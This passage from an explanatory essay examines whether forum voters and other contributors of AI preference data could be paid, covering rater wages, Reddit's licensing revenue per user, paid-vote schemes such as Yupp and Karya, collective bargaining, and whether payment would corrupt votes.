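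Speed is another difficulty. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe what its models should do within the next three months, and the Kenyan lead spent about that long consulting. Zent and colleagues concede that rapid releases can make people's contributions obsolete. That is true of comments on a particular model's mistakes, but general principles last longer. The principle on disability rights came from a 2023 vote, and Anthropic could still use it in a model released the following year.

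These difficulties should be smaller for an existing forum. Its members already know one another's standards and have somewhere to discuss them, and their old threads could supply the examples. In the Community Scorers study, performance levelled off at around 300 ratings per community. Thirty members of r/AskHistorians could produce that many by rating ten answers each, and a developer would learn from their explanations which of the forum's old votes had rewarded good history rather than humour.

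## Has anyone been paid for preference data, and could forum contributors be?

A developer would normally expect to pay those thirty historians to rate answers, but members who vote on r/AskHistorians do similar work unpaid. AI developers pay Reddit and Stack Overflow for access to their content and pay hired raters for new comparisons, but the voters receive none of that money. A few companies have paid people, usually small sums, for comparisons or for copies of their own data. One of the largest of these schemes closed within a year.

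### What a comparison costs

Developers usually buy comparisons from a vendor, which recruits the raters and manages their work. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Developers throw out more of the early batches because the raters are still learning what the buyer wants. Lambert thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

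Another chapter of the same book says a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Simple comparisons by crowd workers can cost less than $1. In 2023 the Stanford researchers behind AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots, put human comparisons at $300 per thousand, or 30 cents each.

Raters receive only part of what developers pay. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company, $12.50 an hour, while Sama's Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Those workers were labelling violent and sexual text for a filter, not comparing responses. In the United States, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America and other campaigners for better pay found a median of $15 an hour. At that rate, someone who makes ten comparisons an hour earns $1.50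 for each. Specialists get much more. Mercor, a vendor that recruits doctors and lawyers, said in 2025 that it paid over $85 an hour on average.

### Thirty-three cents each

What would a forum contributor's share look like? Reddit (2026) told investors that its "other revenue" reached $43 million in the second quarter of the year. PPC Land's *Reddit ad revenue hits $762 million as stock drops* (2026) explains that this line includes data licensing. Reddit had 130.3 million daily users, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. As an illustration, suppose Reddit gave the whole sum to them in equal shares:

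$$\frac{\$43 \text{ million}}{130.3 \text{ million users}} \approx \$0.33 \text{ each for the quarter}$$

The third quarter would have paid slightly more, at 37 cents per user. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports other revenue of $48 million and the same number of users.

The amount each person would get depends heavily on who counts as a contributor. Reddit had 514.6 million weekly users in the second quarter, and if all of them qualified, each would get about 8 cents. Many of them only read, however. If one daily user in twenty contributed anything, those contributors would get $6.60 each. If Reddit instead paid for each of its 27 billion posts and comments, the rate would be about $1.60 per thousand for the quarter, and people who only vote would get nothing.

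Reddit also earns less from licensing than from advertising. Its total revenue was $6.18 per daily user in the second quarter, nearly all of it from advertisers, who pay to appear beside posts that members wrote and ranked by voting. Contributors who want a share of the value they create therefore have more reason to seek a share of advertising revenue than of AI licensing fees.

The other way to value votes is by what they would cost to replace. Suppose a developer couldn't use Stack Exchange and had to commission 15 million comparisons, the number of pairs in the Qwen team's study. At an assumed $1 to $5 each, they would cost $15 million to $75 million. The table, also only an illustration, shows how much the total depends on the price per comparison.

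| Assumed price of one comparison | Cost of 15 million |
|---|---|
| $0.01 (upper limit for an AI judge) | $150,000 |
| $0.30 (crowd workers in 2023) | $4.5 million |
| $1 | $15 million |
| $5 | $75 million |
| $10 (difficult prompts) | $150 million |

A developer would have no good reason to buy 15 million comparisons, however, because in the Qwen team's programming test, forum votes added almost nothing once there were 800,000 labelled pairs. Buying that many comparisons at $1 to $5 each would cost between $800,000 and $4 million, so on that evidence a rich developer should pay a few million dollars at most for the votes. The votes are worth much more to a developer with only a few thousand labelled pairs, but such a developer probably has little money to offer.

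A large total can still mean a tiny share for each person because so many people contributed. A Stack Exchange member whose votes account for 30 of the 15 million pairs would receive $30 to $150 if all the voters sold together at $1 to $5 a pair. If the member tried to sell those 30 pairs alone, the developer would have no reason to pay, because it could do without them.

### What Reddit pays for

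In September 2023, three months after the blackout, Reddit began paying some users through its Contributor Program. Neowin's *Reddit announces Contributor Program making karma actually mean something* describes the program as an attempt to bring people back after the dispute over the API. Readers buy "gold" from Reddit and award it to posts and comments they like, and eligible contributors exchange the gold they receive for cash. At first, only adults in the United States with accounts in good standing were eligible, according to Engadget's *Reddit turns top contributors' Reddit Gold into real-world money*.

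The rate depended on karma, the score members earn from up-votes on their posts and comments. Under the launch terms quoted by Social Media Today, members who had earned 100 to 4,999 karma in a year received $0.90 for each gold, and those who had earned more received $1. According to Neowin, a member needed at least 10 gold in 30 days to be paid, so the smallest payment was $9. Reddit has since made gold a much smaller unit and sells 100 for $1.99.

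This money comes from readers, and Reddit does not add any of its licensing income. The programme also rewards popularity with other members, so someone who casts 10,000 careful votes but never writes anything earns no money. Kotaku's *Reddit might pay you for your best posts but not much* (2023) reported users' fears that it would encourage "karma farming", or posting whatever attracts votes. There is no good public evidence of whether this happened or of how much Reddit has paid out.

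An earlier Reddit scheme had already led to some karma farming. From May 2020, members of r/CryptoCurrency and r/FortNiteBR received cryptocurrency tokens in proportion to their karma. They could sell the tokens, and owning them gave extra weight in community polls, so the scheme was an unusual attempt to combine payment with a say. Members complained that others were posting only to collect tokens, and r/CryptoCurrency voted for several rules to discourage this. Reddit announced the end of the scheme in October 2023, citing regulation and the difficulty of expanding it. The r/CryptoCurrency token lost more than 80% of its value within hours.

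Some contributors did better from Reddit's stock-market listing in March 2024. Reddit reserved shares for selected American moderators and users with high karma, who could buy them at the offering price of $34. The shares closed at $140.67 on July 31, 2026, according to The Straits Times, so anyone who bought and held them had quadrupled their money. But contributors needed money to invest, and Reddit gave them only the chance to buy early.

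### Unpaid votes at Chatbot Arena, paid votes at Yupp

Chatbot Arena began in May 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The votes produce a public ranking, and in return visitors get free use of models that often cost money elsewhere.

The project, now called Arena, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May. In September it began selling evaluations to AI developers. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and said its sales were running at more than $30 million a year. The visitors who made the ranking valuable received no shares or payment, although they knew from the start that they were judging models.

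Developers have also benefited from the data itself. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. They found that training on such data could greatly improve a model's results on similar comparisons. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

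Yupp, which launched in June 2025, offered much the same service but paid for votes. Bankless' *Yupp* reports that the company started with $33 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Users spent credits to send a prompt, chose between two responses and gave reasons such as clarity or accuracy. They then uncovered a digital scratch card, usually worth up to 250 credits, or 25 cents. Yupp sold the feedback, without users' names, to AI companies.

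In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour but estimated the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. The lower estimate is more believable, since earning $6 from scratch cards would take at least 24 of the best ones. Users could withdraw no more than $10 a day or $50 a month. Rewards were partly random in size, so two equally useful judgments could earn very different amounts. Ticking more feedback options also seemed to the reviewer to earn more, which would reward people for ticking boxes they hadn't thought about.

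Yupp attracted 1.3 million users and collected millions of preferences a month, but it had closed by March 2026, according to Failory's *Paid to use AI*. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed a lack of "product market fit" (quoted in AI Directory's *Yupp AI shuts down less than year after launch*). Failory suggests that AI developers increasingly wanted judgments from people with doctorates and other specialists, and that most users soon tired of comparing responses.

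Chatbot Arena had a two-year lead over Yupp, and developers cared about its ranking because everyone else already did, so its success doesn't show that unpaid votes make a better business. But Yupp's failure suggests that ordinary users' preferences about chatbots, even in the millions, don't easily sell for enough to pay the people who supply them. Votes by experienced programmers or mathematicians might sell for more.

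### Pooling Reddit accounts

Members of r/datadao tried to sell the data they had already contributed to Reddit. Vana, a company that builds markets for personal data, started the project in April 2024. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on what to do with shared property, in this case their data. Each member asked Reddit for a copy of their own records, as privacy law allows in some places, and uploaded it to a common pool. Members would then vote on whether to license the pool to AI companies and share the proceeds.

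Vana said that about 141,000 Reddit users joined in the first phase and that 21,000 of them, or 15%, uploaded their full data. Reddit banned the subreddit where members discussed the project and accused Vana of exploiting its system for exporting personal data.

Because these records show which votes came from the same person, they could be more useful than public vote totals for training a reward model. But r/datadao gave out tokens based on karma, which members earn mostly by writing. Someone who had voted for years without posting could therefore supply a valuable record and receive almost no tokens.

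The pool was also very small compared with Reddit's 130 million daily users, and a company with a Reddit licence already had the posts. *Wired* reported in 2025 that Vana had supplied data, including private messages from Reddit, for an experimental language model called Collective-1. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have bought the pool.

### Wages and royalties at Karya

Karya, an Indian nonprofit that grew out of a Microsoft research project, pays people to make data on request. Its workers, many in villages, use a smartphone app to do tasks such as reading sentences aloud in their own language. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Karya paid about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. By then it had paid around $800,000 to 30,000 people, or about $27 each, so most of them had done only a few hours' work.

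Karya also promises royalties. If it resells a dataset, the workers who made it receive the proceeds on top of their wages. Little public evidence shows how much this has added to their income, and it can't add much unless several buyers want the same recordings. Still, it is the clearest working example of a rule that forum contributors might want, which is that workers keep a claim on later uses of their data.

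Most of this data is speech, but Karya's workers have compared models too. For *Pariksha* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues at Microsoft worked with Karya to collect 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Some evaluators rated single responses and others chose between two. Forums would be a poor source of such data, since few have many threads in Odia or Malayalam.

Karya can pay royalties because it recorded who made each item and sells the data itself. Stack Exchange and Reddit keep similar records of votes, so they could calculate each voter's share, but voters would have difficulty persuading them to do it.

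### Bargaining together

Arguments that platforms should pay for data often begin with *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues. Companies usually treat data as capital, a by-product of people's use of free services that belongs to whoever collects it. The economists contrast this with treating data as labour, something people make and should mainly benefit from. They argue that paying nothing gives people little reason to supply careful data, and that a few large platforms can keep the price at zero because users have nowhere else to sell. They therefore propose data unions that would bargain for everyone.

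A vote on a technical answer fits this account better than most data does, because the voter has read the answer and judged it, whereas a record of which pages someone opened takes no effort to produce. Even if voting is a hobby, voters could still have a claim to payment, just as a musician who enjoys playing still expects a share when a company sells the recording.

The sums have so far been much smaller than supporters hoped. At the second quarter's rate, a family of four daily Reddit users would share $5.28 a year. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl imagined a future in which a family of four might earn more than $20,000 a year from data, though they assumed a far larger AI industry and counted many kinds of data besides votes.

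Bargaining together can still change the price, because one group's votes can often substitute for another's. Suppose votes from either a mathematics forum or a physics forum would improve a reward model by 8 points, and votes from both would improve it by 9. A developer that already has one forum's votes gains only 1 point from the other's, so a forum that bargains alone can't ask for much. If the forums refuse to sell separately, they can bargain over all 9 points.

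Economists have a standard way to divide such a total, called the Shapley value. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. The mathematics forum adds 8 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is

$$\frac{8 + (9 - 8)}{2} = 4.5$$

and the physics forum's is the same. The two values add up to 9, whereas paying each forum only for what the developer would lose without it would account for just 2 of the 9 points.

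Any threat to withhold data has to be believable. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated how a film recommendation system would perform if users withheld their ratings. They compared strikes, in which people keep using the service but deny it their data, with boycotts, in which they leave. They concluded that large strikes could do real damage, though less than boycotts of the same size, in which the company also loses customers. When the strikers had similar tastes, the recommendations got worse mainly for people like them who had not joined. A strike by a forum's historians would have the same drawback, since it would leave the model less able to judge history.

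Forum voters would find a strike harder still. Suppose each doubling of the votes improves a model by the same amount, which is close to what the Qwen team saw on its tests with planted flaws. If a share $p$ of the votes disappears, the developer loses

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} \text{ doublings.}$$

If 10% of voters went on strike, and they cast 10% of the votes, the developer's supply of votes would shrink by 0.15 of a doubling. Even losing half the votes would reduce it by only one doubling. Developers also keep copies of old votes, so strikers can withhold only new ones.

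Users have more power when they give their data to a company's competitor than when they withhold it, because the first data a competitor receives is the most useful. In later simulations of this strategy, called "conscious data contribution", Vincent and Hecht (2021) found that a fairly small share of users could bring the competitor close to the larger company's accuracy. Stack Exchange members might do this for an open model whose terms they liked, if the company let them export their votes. Paying customers would then have less reason to buy the votes.

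In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that people who produce information should bargain with AI developers through organisations that represent them. They want researchers to build tools that estimate what each group's data is worth, and governments to support these organisations. Without government support, US antitrust law could be an obstacle, because it generally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price. Unions have an exemption, but it protects workers, and forum voters aren't employed to vote.

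The proposal is mainly meant for journalists and artists, who at least have copyrights to license. Voters probably don't, so they'd have to bargain with the platform rather than directly with developers. Their best leverage is the work that a platform needs every day, which Stack Exchange's moderators used to win concessions in 2023. Bargaining can also cover more than money. The Straits Times reports that Reddit wants chatbots to credit it and send readers to its site. Reddit's members could ask for something similar, such as credit for their community or an opt-out from training.

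AI judges limit what anyone can charge for preference data. If a language model can make an acceptable comparison for under a cent, an ordinary vote won't sell for much more, however well the voters organise. Forum contributors would do best on questions where AI judges are unreliable and a developer wants to know what their particular community thinks.

### Would payment spoil the votes?

Some people who vote for free might stop if someone offered them a few cents. Economists call this crowding out. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli students door to door to collect donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs who were promised 1% of what they collected, at the researchers' expense, averaged 154, and pairs promised 10% averaged 219.

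The evidence on blood donation is more mixed. Mellström and Johannesson (2008) asked Swedish students whether they would take a health test to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men's answers hardly changed. In a 2013 review of field studies in *Science*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that 18 of 19 incentives, such as gift cards, had increased actual blood donations.

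Evidence from question-and-answer sites is more relevant but also mixed. Google Answers, which closed to new questions in 2006, let people set a price for an answer. Harper and colleagues (2008) posted questions to it and to several free sites, and found that paid answers were usually better and improved with the price. Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) found in another Google Answers experiment that higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones. Both studies looked at paying people to write answers, and neither tested how payment affects votes.

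Steemit, a social network launched in 2016, paid cryptocurrency to the writers of popular posts and to people who had voted for those posts, with a bonus for voting early. The payments were meant to reward good judgment, but voters could earn more by guessing what would become popular than by choosing what they liked. People also sold votes through automated accounts. Li and Palanisamy (2019) found that more than 16% of the site's cryptocurrency transfers went to voters they suspected of being bots. A reward model trained on such votes would learn what people expected others to reward.

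But people can manipulate votes even when voters aren't paid. Min and colleagues (2025) calculated that a few hundred dishonest votes on Chatbot Arena could raise a model's rank, which developers have plenty of reason to want. Forum votes have been relatively safe because few people earned anything from a particular answer winning. Paying for each vote would change this, so a platform should avoid it.

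Paying for votes that people have already cast is much safer, because nobody can go back and vote differently to earn more. It could still encourage people to vote in future in the hope of another payment. A platform could reduce that incentive by paying the same amount to everyone who had cast at least, say, 100 votes before a past date. This would be a crude measure of contribution, but the threshold is low and the scheme would be cheap to run.

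A precise division would be much harder. An exact Shapley calculation requires evaluating every possible group of contributors, and even 30 people can form more than a billion groups. Approximations exist, but a platform would still have to decide how to split the value of a winning answer between its author and the people who voted for it. Accounting for payments of 33 cents could easily cost more than the payments.

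Paying the community as a whole avoids most of these problems. Songwriters use collecting societies, which license many songs together, estimate how often each one is played and divide the fees. Forum members could keep the fees in a common fund instead of dividing them. The Wikimedia Foundation does something like this with Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies, including Google, fast and reliable access to Wikipedia's content. The income supports the foundation, which runs the site, instead of going to individual editors. Editors don't control how the foundation spends it, though, so a forum would need its own rules for deciding how to use the money.

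The Swedish experiment suggests that such a fund would also be less likely to discourage volunteers, since the women's willingness to give blood recovered once the money could go to charity. A fund could make use of a sum that would be trivial if divided among 130 million people. A tenth of Reddit's other revenue for the second quarter, for example, would be $4.3 million, enough to pay volunteers to move 4,300 moderation tools to its new platform at the $1,000 an app that Reddit already offers.
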